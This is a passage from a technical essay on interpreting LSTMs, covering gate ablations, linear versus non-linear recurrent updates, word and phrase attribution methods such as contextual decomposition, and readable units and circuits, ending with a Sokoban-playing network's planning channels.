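| Candidate depends on current word only | 80.5 | 76.0 | 37.84 | 90.77 |
| Candidate and gates depend on current word only | 83.3 | 82.9 | 36.98 | 90.53 |
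| No gates | 140.9 | 126.1 | 26.52 | 87.75 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. BLEU measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better. Removing the gates greatly hurt performance, even though the remaining network was still non-linear. Simplifying the candidate value did almost no harm and even improved language modelling. Disconnecting the gates from the hidden state hurt performance somewhat more, but far less than removing them. The comparison favors the full LSTM, because nearly all the training settings had been tuned for it.

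In *Recurrent Additive Networks*, Lee, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2017) matched LSTMs on language modelling benchmarks with a network whose state is a weighted sum of the input vectors, where only the weights depend on context. So accuracy on these tasks depends on interactions between words, but not on every non-linear operation in the LSTM.

### Linear in the state or linear in the input

"Linear" can refer to two different properties of a recurrent network. An update is linear in the state if, for any given word, the new state is a fixed multiple of the old state plus a fixed addition. A network is linear in the input if its output is a sum of separate contributions from the words. Three kinds of update illustrate the difference:

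- $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ is linear in both the state and the input. Early state-space models such as S4 use updates of this kind, though they put non-linear functions between their layers.
- $h_t = a(x_t) \odot h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$ is linear in the state but not in the input, because $a(x_t)$ multiplies whatever the earlier words have put into the state. Mamba, a newer state-space model, works this way.
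- The LSTM's update is linear in neither, because its gates and candidate value also depend on $h_{t-1}$.

A network can therefore be linear in the state and still capture interactions. The odd-or-even network described earlier does this by flipping a stored sign at every 1.

Linear updates also combine neatly. If one word turns the state $h$ into $a_1 h + b_1$ and the next multiplies the result by $a_2$ and adds $b_2$, the two together give

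$$a_2 a_1 h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

In one layer of this kind, a whole phrase multiplies each unit's value by one number and adds another, and neither number depends on what came before the phrase. In an LSTM, the same phrase can have a different kind of effect in every state. Computers can also combine linear updates in any grouping, which lets them process many parts of a text at once during training. This speed is the main reason for the renewed interest in such designs.

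*Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) turned the LSTM itself into a network of this type, called minLSTM. The minLSTM removes the previous hidden state from the gates and the candidate value, and drops the tanh functions and the output gate. On sequences of 4,096 elements, each training step was 1,361 times faster than an LSTM's.

The gates in a single layer of minLSTM cannot take context into account. On a test that requires a network to memorize the relevant symbols and skip the rest, one layer scored 37.6%. Two layers scored 85.7% and three scored 96.0%, because the gates of a higher layer read the output of the layer below, which reflects earlier symbols. In predicting the characters of Shakespeare's works, minLSTM had a test loss of 1.555, compared with 1.547 for a transformer and 1.575 for Mamba. Feng and colleagues also note that the linear recurrent unit, a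 2023 design whose state consists of complex numbers, performed about as well as state-space models.

Newer comparisons at larger scale support the same conclusion. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) found a way to train non-linear recurrent networks quickly and used it for an LSTM variant with about 7 billion weights. To make this practical, they made each unit's gates depend only on that unit's own past. The variant reached a perplexity of 9.16, better than a transformer's 9.55 but worse than the 8.62 of Mamba-2, whose update is linear in the state.

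Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M$^2$RNN*, argue that older non-linear networks do worse at language modelling because their memory is small, not because their updates are non-linear. They gave a non-linear network a matrix as its state, where a GRU has only a vector. In models with 7 billion weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 14.80 for the GRU, 13.80 for the new network and 13.73 for Mamba-2, whose update is linear in the state. With enough memory, it made little difference whether the update was linear.

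### Tracking a changing state

A linear update limits a network more when the network has to track something that keeps changing. The simplest test is parity, the same odd-or-even task. In single-layer networks, Danieli and colleagues measured 100% accuracy for their LSTM and GRU variants but 51% for Mamba-2, about what guessing would give. They take this as evidence that non-linearity is important.

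That reading is too strong, because the sign-flipping network solves parity with a linear update. Mamba fails because its multipliers are never negative, so it can shrink a stored value but cannot flip its sign. *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) discusses proofs of this limit. In *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026), networks that multiply the input by the state, with no other non-linearity, learned to track five parities at once with five hidden units. Counting in threes takes a little more than flipping a sign, but a network can do it with another linear operation, rotating a point by a third of a circle at each step. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (2026) cites a proof that linear updates need non-real eigenvalues, which produce rotations of this sort, to count in cycles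 whose length is not a power of two.

A harder test is to follow five cups as someone keeps swapping them. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that S4 and Mamba, unlike ordinary recurrent networks, cannot do this for sequences of arbitrary length, assuming that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input. But a swap is a linear operation on a list of positions, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that linear networks can follow the cups if each input can change how their units mix. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) reports that non-linear recurrent networks can solve other problems that are probably out of reach for linear ones, and that they are harder to train in parallel for the same reason.

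A network that can solve a task in theory does not always learn to solve it. Mishra and colleagues trained several networks to track the order of three objects as they were rearranged over 128 steps. One linear design that can represent the task did almost perfectly up to 256 steps and then got worse. A GRU and their own non-linear network stayed above 99% up to 512 steps. The claim that non-linear relationships explain performance is much better supported for tasks like these than for reviews. Yet the rule is easy to state, since the network only has to apply each rearrangement to the current order.

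In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), Siems, Grazzi and colleagues studied a case closer to real programs, in which the input does not always show which change has taken place. Linear networks did well when every change was visible, but they could be worse than non-linear ones when some were hidden. This is probably because the network then has to track how probable each state is. When new evidence rules out some states, the network must rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and that step is not linear in the network's state.

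## Can a prediction be divided among words and phrases?

If an LSTM labels a review hostile and a user disagrees, the user may only need to know which words led to that label, not how the whole LSTM works. Attribution methods give each word or phrase a score for its contribution to the prediction. There are several reasonable ways to compute these scores, but their results often conflict, sometimes even about whether a word made the prediction more or less likely.

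### Scores for single words

Leave-one-out is the simplest method. It replaces a word's vector with zeros, runs the network again and records how much the output drops. This takes one extra run per word.

Gradient times input takes less computation, since it needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the numbers in a word's vector change slightly. Multiplying it by the vector estimates the word's whole effect as if the network were linear. The estimate is poor wherever the output does not change linearly with the vector.

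Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference between the outputs for $x$ and the baseline $x'$. The user has to choose the baseline, however, and text has no obvious one. Murdoch and colleagues chose a sequence of periods after long experimentation and advice from the method's creators.

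Cell decomposition uses the earlier formula that writes the final cell state as a sum with one term per word. Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, add up these terms in word order and score each word by the change it makes to the tanh of the running total. To test whether the scores were informative, they collected high-scoring phrases and built a classifier that only searches for them. It classified 86.5% of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 95.3% for the LSTM.

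Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is the method mentioned earlier that passes the output score backwards. At a weighted sum, each input receives a share of the score in proportion to what it added. For the product of a gate and a signal, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) introduced a rule in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* that gives the signal all the credit and the gate none. They argued that the gate's influence is already counted, because the gate determined how large the product was and therefore how much credit the product received.

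Arras and colleagues later justified this rule in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its slopes at a nearby point. They expanded around the nearest point where the product is zero. The signal is zero there, so changing the gate doesn't change the product, and the gate gets no credit. The result is exact only if the LSTM uses a simpler function than tanh. They also tried splitting the credit between gate and signal equally, in proportion to their values, or in proportion to their absolute values. Deleting the words these alternatives scored highest from film reviews worked hardly better than deleting words at random.

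The two-unit network from earlier shows how far the methods can differ. For "not good", its output is −0.61. Suppose that "not" is an input with the value 1 when present and 0 when absent, that it sets the gates directly, and that the baseline is an empty text. The methods then give these scores:

| Method | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −1.22 | −0.61 | −1.83 |
| Gradient times input | −0.60 | −0.34 | −0.94 |
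| Integrated gradients | −0.71 | +0.10 | −0.61 |
| Shapley values | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| LRP, all credit to the signal | 0 | −0.61 | −0.61 |

These numbers are all correct. The leave-one-out scores correctly measure the effect of each deletion, since the output would be 0 without "good" and +0.61 without "not". Cell decomposition and LRP give "not" a score of zero because it writes nothing to the store and acts only through the gates. But a reader who saw only those two rows would conclude that "not" was irrelevant to the prediction.

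The same thing happened in a trained network. Arras and colleagues studied a game in which coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. Their simplified LSTM stored whether the player had the moneybag and used this to open the input gate of a coin counter. LRP gave the moneybag no score when all the credit went to signals, but did give it a score when the credit was split equally or proportionally between the signal and the gate.

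In an ordinary LSTM, a word such as "not" usually also writes something to the store, so it does get a score under the signal-only rule. In the 2017 study of film reviews, "n't" counted against the class "very negative" when followed by "waste" and in favor of it when followed by "worth". These scores show that the network treats "n't" differently in the two contexts, but a single score per word still cannot show which other words that word combined with.

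### How contextual decomposition works

Contextual decomposition (CD), the method of Murdoch and colleagues, scores phrases of any length. This makes it possible to compare the score of "used to be my favorite" with the scores of its parts. After choosing a phrase, we run the LSTM as usual but split both of the vectors it carries forward into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

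The $\beta$ parts hold what comes from the phrase alone, and the $\gamma$ parts hold the rest, including any joint effect of the phrase and the words around it. All four parts start at zero.

The method first turns each gate into a sum. The input gate is the sigmoid of up to four terms, which come from the current word, the two parts of the previous hidden state, and the bias. CD rewrites it as four separate contributions:

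$$i_t = L(W_i x_t) + L(V_i \beta_{t-1}) + L(V_i \gamma_{t-1}) + L(b_i)$$

Dividing the output of a sigmoid or tanh among the terms of its input requires a choice, because the sigmoid of a sum is not the sum of the sigmoids, and the same is true of tanh. For example, tanh(1 + 1) is 0.964. If we start from zero and add one term at a time, the first term gets tanh(1), or 0.762, and the second gets the remaining 0.202. Adding the terms in the opposite order swaps their shares, and nothing about the function favors either order.

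Cell decomposition avoids the problem by following the order of the words, but the four terms inside a gate all arrive at once. CD therefore averages over all possible orders, which gives each term 0.482 in the example. For two terms, the formula is

$$L(y_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\tanh(y_1 + y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\bigr]$$

This is a Shapley value for each term inside one squashing function, not for each word of the text. If one of the terms is a bias, Murdoch and colleagues always put it first and average only over the orderings of the other terms.

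The current word's contribution counts towards the phrase if the word is in it, and towards the rest of the text otherwise. Each gate and the candidate value then has three parts: $\beta$ from the phrase, $\gamma$ from the rest of the text and $b$ from the bias. The products in the cell-state equation can now be multiplied out. Multiplying the forget gate by the two parts of the previous cell state gives six products, and multiplying the input gate by the candidate value gives nine.

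CD assigns five of these 15 products to the phrase:

$$\beta^c_t = (f^\beta + f^b) \odot \beta^c_{t-1} + i^\beta \odot (g^\beta + g^b) + i^b \odot g^\beta$$

The other ten products go to the remainder, $\gamma^c_t$. They are the product of two biases and every product with a factor from outside the phrase.

Finally, CD splits $\tanh(c_t)$ between the two parts by the same averaging and multiplies each part by the whole output gate:

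$$\beta_t = o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t), \qquad \gamma_t = o_t \odot L(\gamma^c_t)$$

After the last word, $W\beta_T$ is the phrase's score for each class. Because this score feeds into the softmax, people can read it on the same scale as logistic regression coefficients. $W\beta_T$ and $W\gamma_T$ always add up to the LSTM's score.

In the two-unit network, suppose the phrase being scored is "good" within "not good". With the bias first, the first unit's input gate of 0.1 splits into 0.9 from the bias and −0.8 from "not", and the second unit's gate of 0.9 splits into 0.1 and +0.8. Only the bias parts count toward the phrase, so "good" scores 0.9 × 0.762 − 0.1 × 0.762, or +0.61, the same as it would on its own. "Not" alone scores 0, and "not good" scores −0.61. Subtracting the scores of the two words from the score of "not good" leaves an interaction of −1.22. This matches how a person would explain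 the output, which is that "good" is positive and "not" reversed it.

### What the experiments found

Murdoch and colleagues compared CD with four other methods on LSTMs trained on the Treebank and Yelp reviews. They first scored single words and correlated the scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression. They then looked for Treebank reviews in which a phrase covering one third to two thirds of the text has the opposite sentiment to the whole review. The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how well each method's scores separate the positive phrases from the negative ones. It is 1 when the two groups of scores don't overlap and the positive phrases score higher.

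| Method | Correlation, Treebank | Correlation, Yelp | Separation of phrases, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Contextual decomposition | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

CD was best on two of the three measures, and cell decomposition was slightly better on Yelp. Integrated gradients did well on single words but gave negative scores to 87% of the positive phrases.

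In "used to be my favorite", the other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative. CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Murdoch and colleagues then searched the Yelp reviews for similar cases, where a strongly positive or negative phrase of up to five words contains a part with the opposite sentiment. Every method but CD gave the positive and negative parts nearly identical distributions of scores.

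They also extracted negation from the LSTM, using the same subtraction as in "not good". The interaction scores for phrases like "isn't a bad film" and phrases like "isn't very interesting" formed two clearly separate groups, both at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Leave-one-out, the only other method compared that can produce interaction scores, also detected some of the negations, but its two groups overlapped around zero. This result is decent evidence that the LSTM had learned a general way of handling negation, and it partly describes one of the relationships that, according to the black-box argument, nobody can describe.

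However, the phrase tests count a method as successful if it gives a positive phrase a positive score even inside a negative text. Leave-one-out would fail on "not good", where it gives "good" a score of −0.61, although deleting the word does raise the output by 0.61. The results show that CD is better at measuring the sentiment of a phrase by itself, but not that the other methods are wrong about the effects of changing the text.

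### Choices that the LSTM does not settle

One weak point of CD is that it multiplies the phrase's part by the whole output gate, even though the gate depends on the entire text so far. If words outside the phrase raise an output gate from 0.5 to 0.9, the phrase's part of that entry becomes 80% larger without any change in the phrase. This violates the definition, which requires the score to be due "solely" to the phrase. Murdoch and colleagues found that splitting this gate as well did not improve their results.

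They put the bias first for the same reason. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) object that this gives the bias too large a share, because its contribution no longer depends on the size of the other terms. They average over all orders instead. In the two-unit network, this would reduce the score of "good" in "not good" from +0.61 to +0.37, while the score of "good" alone would stay at +0.61. Their objection is reasonable, but the fixed order gives the more intuitive answer in this example.

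Picking rules by their results could make an explanation more plausible without making it more faithful, if the results only measure agreement with what people expect. This problem particularly affects the comparison with logistic regression. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, call the comparison "not adequate" because the linear model ignores word order and context, while the LSTM can use both. A perfect correlation would suggest that the LSTM uses words much as a linear model does, which would leave little reason to use an LSTM. In the two-unit network, where the best linear coefficients are all zero, the comparison could not distinguish a good method from a bad one.

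Still, the comparison is a sensible first check. On the Treebank, the linear model was only four points less accurate than the LSTM, so most words probably have similar effects in both. A method that scored "awful" as positive would be suspect. But a difference between 0.52 and 0.56 is weak evidence of which method is more faithful. Arras and colleagues also tested the methods on small arithmetic tasks with known answers, where CD worked for adding two numbers but failed for subtracting them.

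Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, found a further problem: a phrase's score depends on the words around it. The averaging rule causes this. Suppose the phrase contributes 1 inside a tanh. Its score is 0.762 if the rest of the text contributes 0, 0.482 if the rest contributes 1, and 0.396 if the rest contributes 2. To measure the interaction between two phrases, we need to know what each does on its own, and CD does not quite provide that.

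They also tried scoring a phrase by feeding it to the LSTM by itself and using the output. On their Treebank LSTM, this did better than CD on both measures. The scores had a correlation of 0.56 with human ratings of phrases, compared with 0.47 for CD. For single words, the correlation with linear coefficients was 0.68, compared with 0.62 for CD.

### Later versions

*Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) extended CD to other kinds of network and added a way to choose which phrases to show. Its method, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), starts with single words and repeatedly extends phrases by a neighboring word, preferring extensions that change the score the most. For "not very good", it first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which makes the phrase negative.

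An LSTM wrongly classified one film review as positive. ACD correctly scored the phrase "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a long phrase about the film's failure to rise above the ordinary as negative, but the two joined together scored positive. The error therefore came from how the LSTM combined the phrases, which a list of word scores would not have shown.

ACD also changes the rules for the split, because the original rules did not work well on deep image networks. Singh and colleagues apply the squashing function to the phrase's part alone and assign the rest of the output to the other part. In the tanh(1 + 1) example, the phrase gets 0.762 and the rest gets 0.202, as if the phrase were always added first. This removes the dependence on context at this step, but ACD reintroduces it by dividing each bias in proportion to the sizes of the two parts.

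To test whether the explanations were useful, researchers asked eleven graduate students to pick the more accurate of two models using explanations of individual predictions. For film reviews, the students beat guessing only with ACD and CD, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant. The students also ranked ACD highest for making them trust a model, though people can trust an explanation that is not faithful. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) lists a later method, HEDGE, that builds its hierarchy in the opposite direction, from the whole text down to its parts.

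Jumelet and colleagues left the LSTM unchanged but questioned how CD assigns the 15 products. Suppose a network must choose between "greet" and "greets" after "The boys near the car". The subject determines which form is correct, but the words in between determine when that form is needed. If a gate controlled by those words releases the information about "boys", CD puts the product in the remainder, so the subject gets no credit for that information. Jumelet and colleagues therefore assign a product to the phrase if the signal comes from the phrase, even when the gate depends on other words. They took this idea from LRP.

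In the two-unit network, their rule changes the score of "good" in "not good" from +0.61 to −0.61. The sign reverses because the rule moves one kind of product from the remainder to the phrase. The network and the 15 products stay the same. Both scores are useful. The original rule measures what "good" contributes apart from its context, and the new one measures what the network did with it in this context.

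With this version, Jumelet and colleagues studied an LSTM trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. Its predictions of plural verbs depended strongly on the subject, but its predictions of singular verbs did not, because the network's biases already favored the singular. Gender worked similarly, so the network defaults to singular and masculine unless a word indicates otherwise. They got similar results with a second LSTM. They had originally kept the bias first in every order, and when they switched to averaging over all orders, the scores changed but the conclusions did not, which makes the finding more convincing than any single score.

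Jin and colleagues addressed the dependence on context by averaging over many contexts. Their sampling and occlusion method (SOC) uses a language model to generate alternative contexts for a phrase. In each one, it measures how much the output of the model being explained changes when padding replaces the phrase, and averages the changes. A companion method, SCD, does the same averaging within CD's equations. The table shows the correlation between each method's phrase scores and human ratings on the Treebank, for an LSTM and for BERT, a transformer.

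| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CD | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| ACD | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| SCD | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.56 | 0.66 |

SOC works without access to the network's internals. But an average over many texts describes how the model usually treats a phrase, which may differ from how it treated the phrase in the review being explained. For the LSTM, both new methods are also only about 0.01 better than feeding it the phrase alone.

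*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to transformers. Attention heads in a transformer compute weighted averages of the vectors at different positions in the text. The weights come from products of two vectors, so the method can expand those products and sort the terms much as CD does for gates. Hsu and colleagues mostly use it to trace how one internal component influences another, rather than how words influence the output. They aim to find the circuit of attention heads responsible for a task, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

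Researchers had already worked out circuits by hand for three tasks. The method recovered these circuits with an average score of 97%, where 100% means ranking every head in the circuit above every head outside it. It took seconds, while an earlier automatic method often took hours. The hand-made circuits could be incomplete, but Hsu and colleagues also tested the circuits their method found by removing the model's other heads. These circuits fully reproduced the model's performance with fewer components than competing methods needed. Removing heads is a more direct test than checking agreement with a linear model or human ratings.

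### Proofs that attribution can fail

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attribution method cannot be reliable in general if it meets two popular requirements, completeness and linearity. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, in a model without interactions, each input gets the score it would get by itself. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, both meet these requirements.

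A model with a single input shows the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2. Any complete method must give the input a score of $f(2) - f(0)$. One model's output rises steadily from 0 to 2. Another's rises from 0 to 3 at the halfway point and then falls to 2. The input scores +2 in both models, but increasing it slightly would raise the first model's output and lower the second's. The score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the actual input, so it doesn't show whether the output is rising or falling at the actual input.

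Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. Suppose a rule uses an input's score to decide whether increasing that input would raise or lower the output. The accuracy it can guarantee for rising models and the accuracy it can guarantee for falling ones add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin already reaches that total, with 50% for each. The theorem assumes that the model could be any function in a rich set that includes simple piecewise linear functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet.

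Attribution methods might work better on real networks than the theorem implies, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested them on trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images all the methods did about as well as guessing.

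One reply is that the theorem applies only to some methods and some questions. Plain gradients are not complete, but they reliably show whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. CD's word scores are not complete either: in "not good" they are 0 and +0.61, which do not add up to the output of −0.61. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to CD, but this doesn't make CD reliable, because any method that reduces a network to a few numbers will give some different networks the same numbers.

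Another reply, which Bilodeau and colleagues favor, is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model enough times to find out. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model responds to any of ten inputs takes about 20,000 runs. Questions about text can take far fewer runs, because one can measure the effect of deleting a phrase by deleting it and running the LSTM again. This is feasible for every unbroken phrase in a short review, but not for every combination of words.

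Other proofs show conflicts within other sets of requirements. Bilodeau and colleagues cite one by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven about people who want to change a model's decision, such as loan applicants. Near the boundary between two decisions, the best direction of change can suddenly reverse, so a method whose scores always change smoothly cannot always show the best direction.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning that it puts every pair of features in order). If "San" and "Francisco" always occur together in a set of reviews, one LSTM may learn to rely on "San" and an equally accurate one on "Francisco". A faithful ranking would have to put a different word first for each LSTM, so it could not be stable, which requires the same ranking for both. The proof is four lines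 long and has been checked in the proof assistant Lean.

Ranking the two words as tied avoids the contradiction. Someone explaining a single trained LSTM can also give up stability, because the explanation only has to be true of that LSTM. Instability is a bigger problem for anyone who reads the ranking as a fact about the reviews, since retraining the network could reverse it.

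## Can the internal states of an LSTM be read?

Attribution methods relate an LSTM's output to its input but do not describe what the network stores in between. Some researchers have instead examined the hidden and cell states directly, looking for numbers that represent something a person could name. Several teams have found such numbers, usually among many others they could not interpret. Further experiments are needed to find out whether the network depends on the numbers that people can interpret.

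### Single units with a recognizable role

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They then colored each character in passages of text by the value of one cell, a single entry of the cell state. One cell started each line at a high value and declined until the line ended, so its value showed how far along the line the network was. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger as the code became more deeply indented.

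The quotation cell worked over stretches of about 230 characters, although training sent error signals back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell learned its role on short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. This is plausible because several cells had forget gates above 0.9 almost all the time, so they kept their values for very long periods.

Most cells had no such interpretation. In a blog post, Karpathy (2015) estimated that about 5% of the cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. He also warned that such conclusions are "slightly hand-wavy", because the network spreads much of its information over a very large state.

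The share of readable units can be much higher when the task consists of tracking a few separate quantities. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) describes an LSTM with eight hidden units that checked whether each of six kinds of brackets balanced in a string that mixed them all. Six of the eight units behaved like separate counters. A four-unit network that had to check whether two kinds of brackets were properly nested seemed to use a more complicated counting strategy, and it failed.

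The best-known readable unit comes from a much larger network. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. Its only task was to predict the next byte, roughly the next character. When they then trained a logistic regression on the network's final state to classify reviews as positive or negative, one unit contributed far more than the others. A threshold on that unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

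Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network wrote text. With the unit held at 1, the network produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!" With it held at −1, the network wrote of "a waste of time and money", although some of the negative reviews still contained positive sentences. The unit therefore influences what the network writes, which a colored passage or a classifier could not have shown.

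### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

*The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) explains how several units in one LSTM cooperate. The network had 1,300 units and had learned to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. The researchers gave it the beginnings of sentences and checked whether it preferred the correct form of the verb, such as "greets" or "greet". They then repeated the test once for each unit, ablating that unit by fixing its activation at zero.

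Only two units had a large effect. Ablating unit 776 lowered accuracy when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did so when it was singular. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, where guessing would give 50%. A dash means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Beginning of the sentence | Intact network | Without the plural unit | Without the singular unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy … | 100 | – | – |
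| The boys … | 100 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars … | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car … | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars … | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

When the network reads "boys", the plural unit's input gate opens and the unit stores a value for "plural". The input gate then closes, so "car" cannot overwrite the value, and the forget gate stays close to 1, which preserves the value until the verb. The unit's outgoing weights have opposite signs for singular and plural verb forms, so the stored value favors the plural ones. The singular unit works the same way, with singular and plural swapped.

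These gates need a signal that marks when the subject has ended and when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that carry information about sentence structure, and found that the activity of unit 1150 rises from the subject to the main verb and drops right afterwards. Its weights are exceptionally positive into the forget gates of both number units and exceptionally negative into their input gates, so while it is active, the number units tend to keep their stored values and ignore new nouns. The evidence for this is mainly the weights, because the ablation test removed a whole group of structure-related units at once. That removal reduced accuracy on most sentences with a noun between subject and verb.

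The account also predicted that if the circuit can hold only one grammatical number at a time, it should struggle with "The boy that the farmer near the fathers watches knows the daughters". The circuit is still holding the number of "boy" for "knows" when the network needs the number of "farmer" for "watches". Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) tested this with an Italian network in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*. The network's accuracy on the inner verb fell below chance, while Italian speakers stayed above chance. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020) explains that the inner verb has to rely on other units that follow the most recent noun, and here that noun, "fathers", has the wrong number.

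A description that correctly predicts a new kind of error is much more convincing than one that fits sentences people have already looked at. The circuit also recurred across training runs. In all 20 Italian networks that Lakretz and colleagues tested, ablating at most three units reduced accuracy to chance for plural subjects followed by a singular noun. In 19 of them, the most important unit opened and closed its gates as described above. In seven networks, however, a single unit stored both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other.

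### Why readable units may not be the important ones

A unit can carry information that the network also stores elsewhere, as the sentiment unit seems to. *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (Donnelly and Roegiest, 2019) reports that removing this unit from a sentiment classifier's features barely changed accuracy and sometimes improved it. A classifier that used 100 randomly chosen units did better than one that used the sentiment unit alone.

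This does not contradict the 92.30%. Radford and colleagues compared the unit with the entire state and concluded that almost everything the network retains about sentiment is in that one number. But they would have gotten the same figures if a second copy of the information were spread across the other 4,095 units. Telling the two cases apart requires removing the unit. So the sentiment unit is sufficient for classifying most reviews and can steer the text the network writes, but it is not necessary for classification.

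A readable unit's label may also be slightly wrong. Donnelly and Roegiest used adversarial examples to show that the network's final state is particularly sensitive to the end of a text, so a unit that seems to track the sentiment of a whole review may partly be tracking the sentiment of its last few sentences.

Ablating units one at a time can also miss important units. In the agreement network, no single ablation had much effect on short sentences such as "The boy greets". Lakretz and colleagues found ten further units that encode the number of the latest noun, and ablating all ten together significantly reduced accuracy on easy sentences. Each of these units can be removed without harm because the others encode the same information. Researchers cannot try every combination of a useful size, since 1,300 units form 844,350 pairs and about 365 million triples.

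Even a clean ablation result may mislead us about how a network encodes information. In the two-unit network that reads "not bad", removing the first unit gives "good" and "bad" the wrong sign but leaves "not good" and "not bad" correct. We could not tell from this result that the network stores the sentiment in the sum of the two units.

### A network that plans its moves in Sokoban

The fullest account of a trained network of this family is of one that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player moves around a grid and has to push every box onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Good players therefore have to plan.

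Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a convolutional LSTM that had learned the game by trial and error over two billion moves. It received a reward for solving a level and a small penalty for each step, and nobody built a planning procedure into it. It solves 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of a set of medium-difficulty levels. Most of the tests described below used the medium-difficulty set.

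The state of an ordinary LSTM is a list of numbers, but this network's state is a stack of maps, called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The network has three layers with 32 channels each, for a total of 96. It updates a square's values from the square itself and its eight neighbors, using the same 3 × 3 grids of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board. All three layers run three times before each move.

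Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found 59 that contain plans, which they call path channels. A strong value in a "box right" channel at some square means that if a box gets to that square, the player will push it right. Other path channels do the same for the player's own steps or combine several directions. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term channels cover later ones. The network needs both when two boxes have to pass through the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then moves to a short-term channel.

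### How the network builds and corrects a plan

Because each path channel is a map of the board, the weights between channels are also readable. Suppose a corridor has six squares in a row, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6. The player has to push the box right on squares 1 to 5. In an idealized version of the network, this happens:

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets switch on the "box right" channel at square 1, where the box is, and at square 5, next to the target.
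2. A forward kernel passes the activation one square to the right, and a backward kernel passes it one square to the left. Squares 2 and 4 are now on as well.
3. At the next update both ends reach square 3, and the plan is complete.

Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn a corner. They are weaker than the kernels for going straight, so a path continues straight until something stops it.

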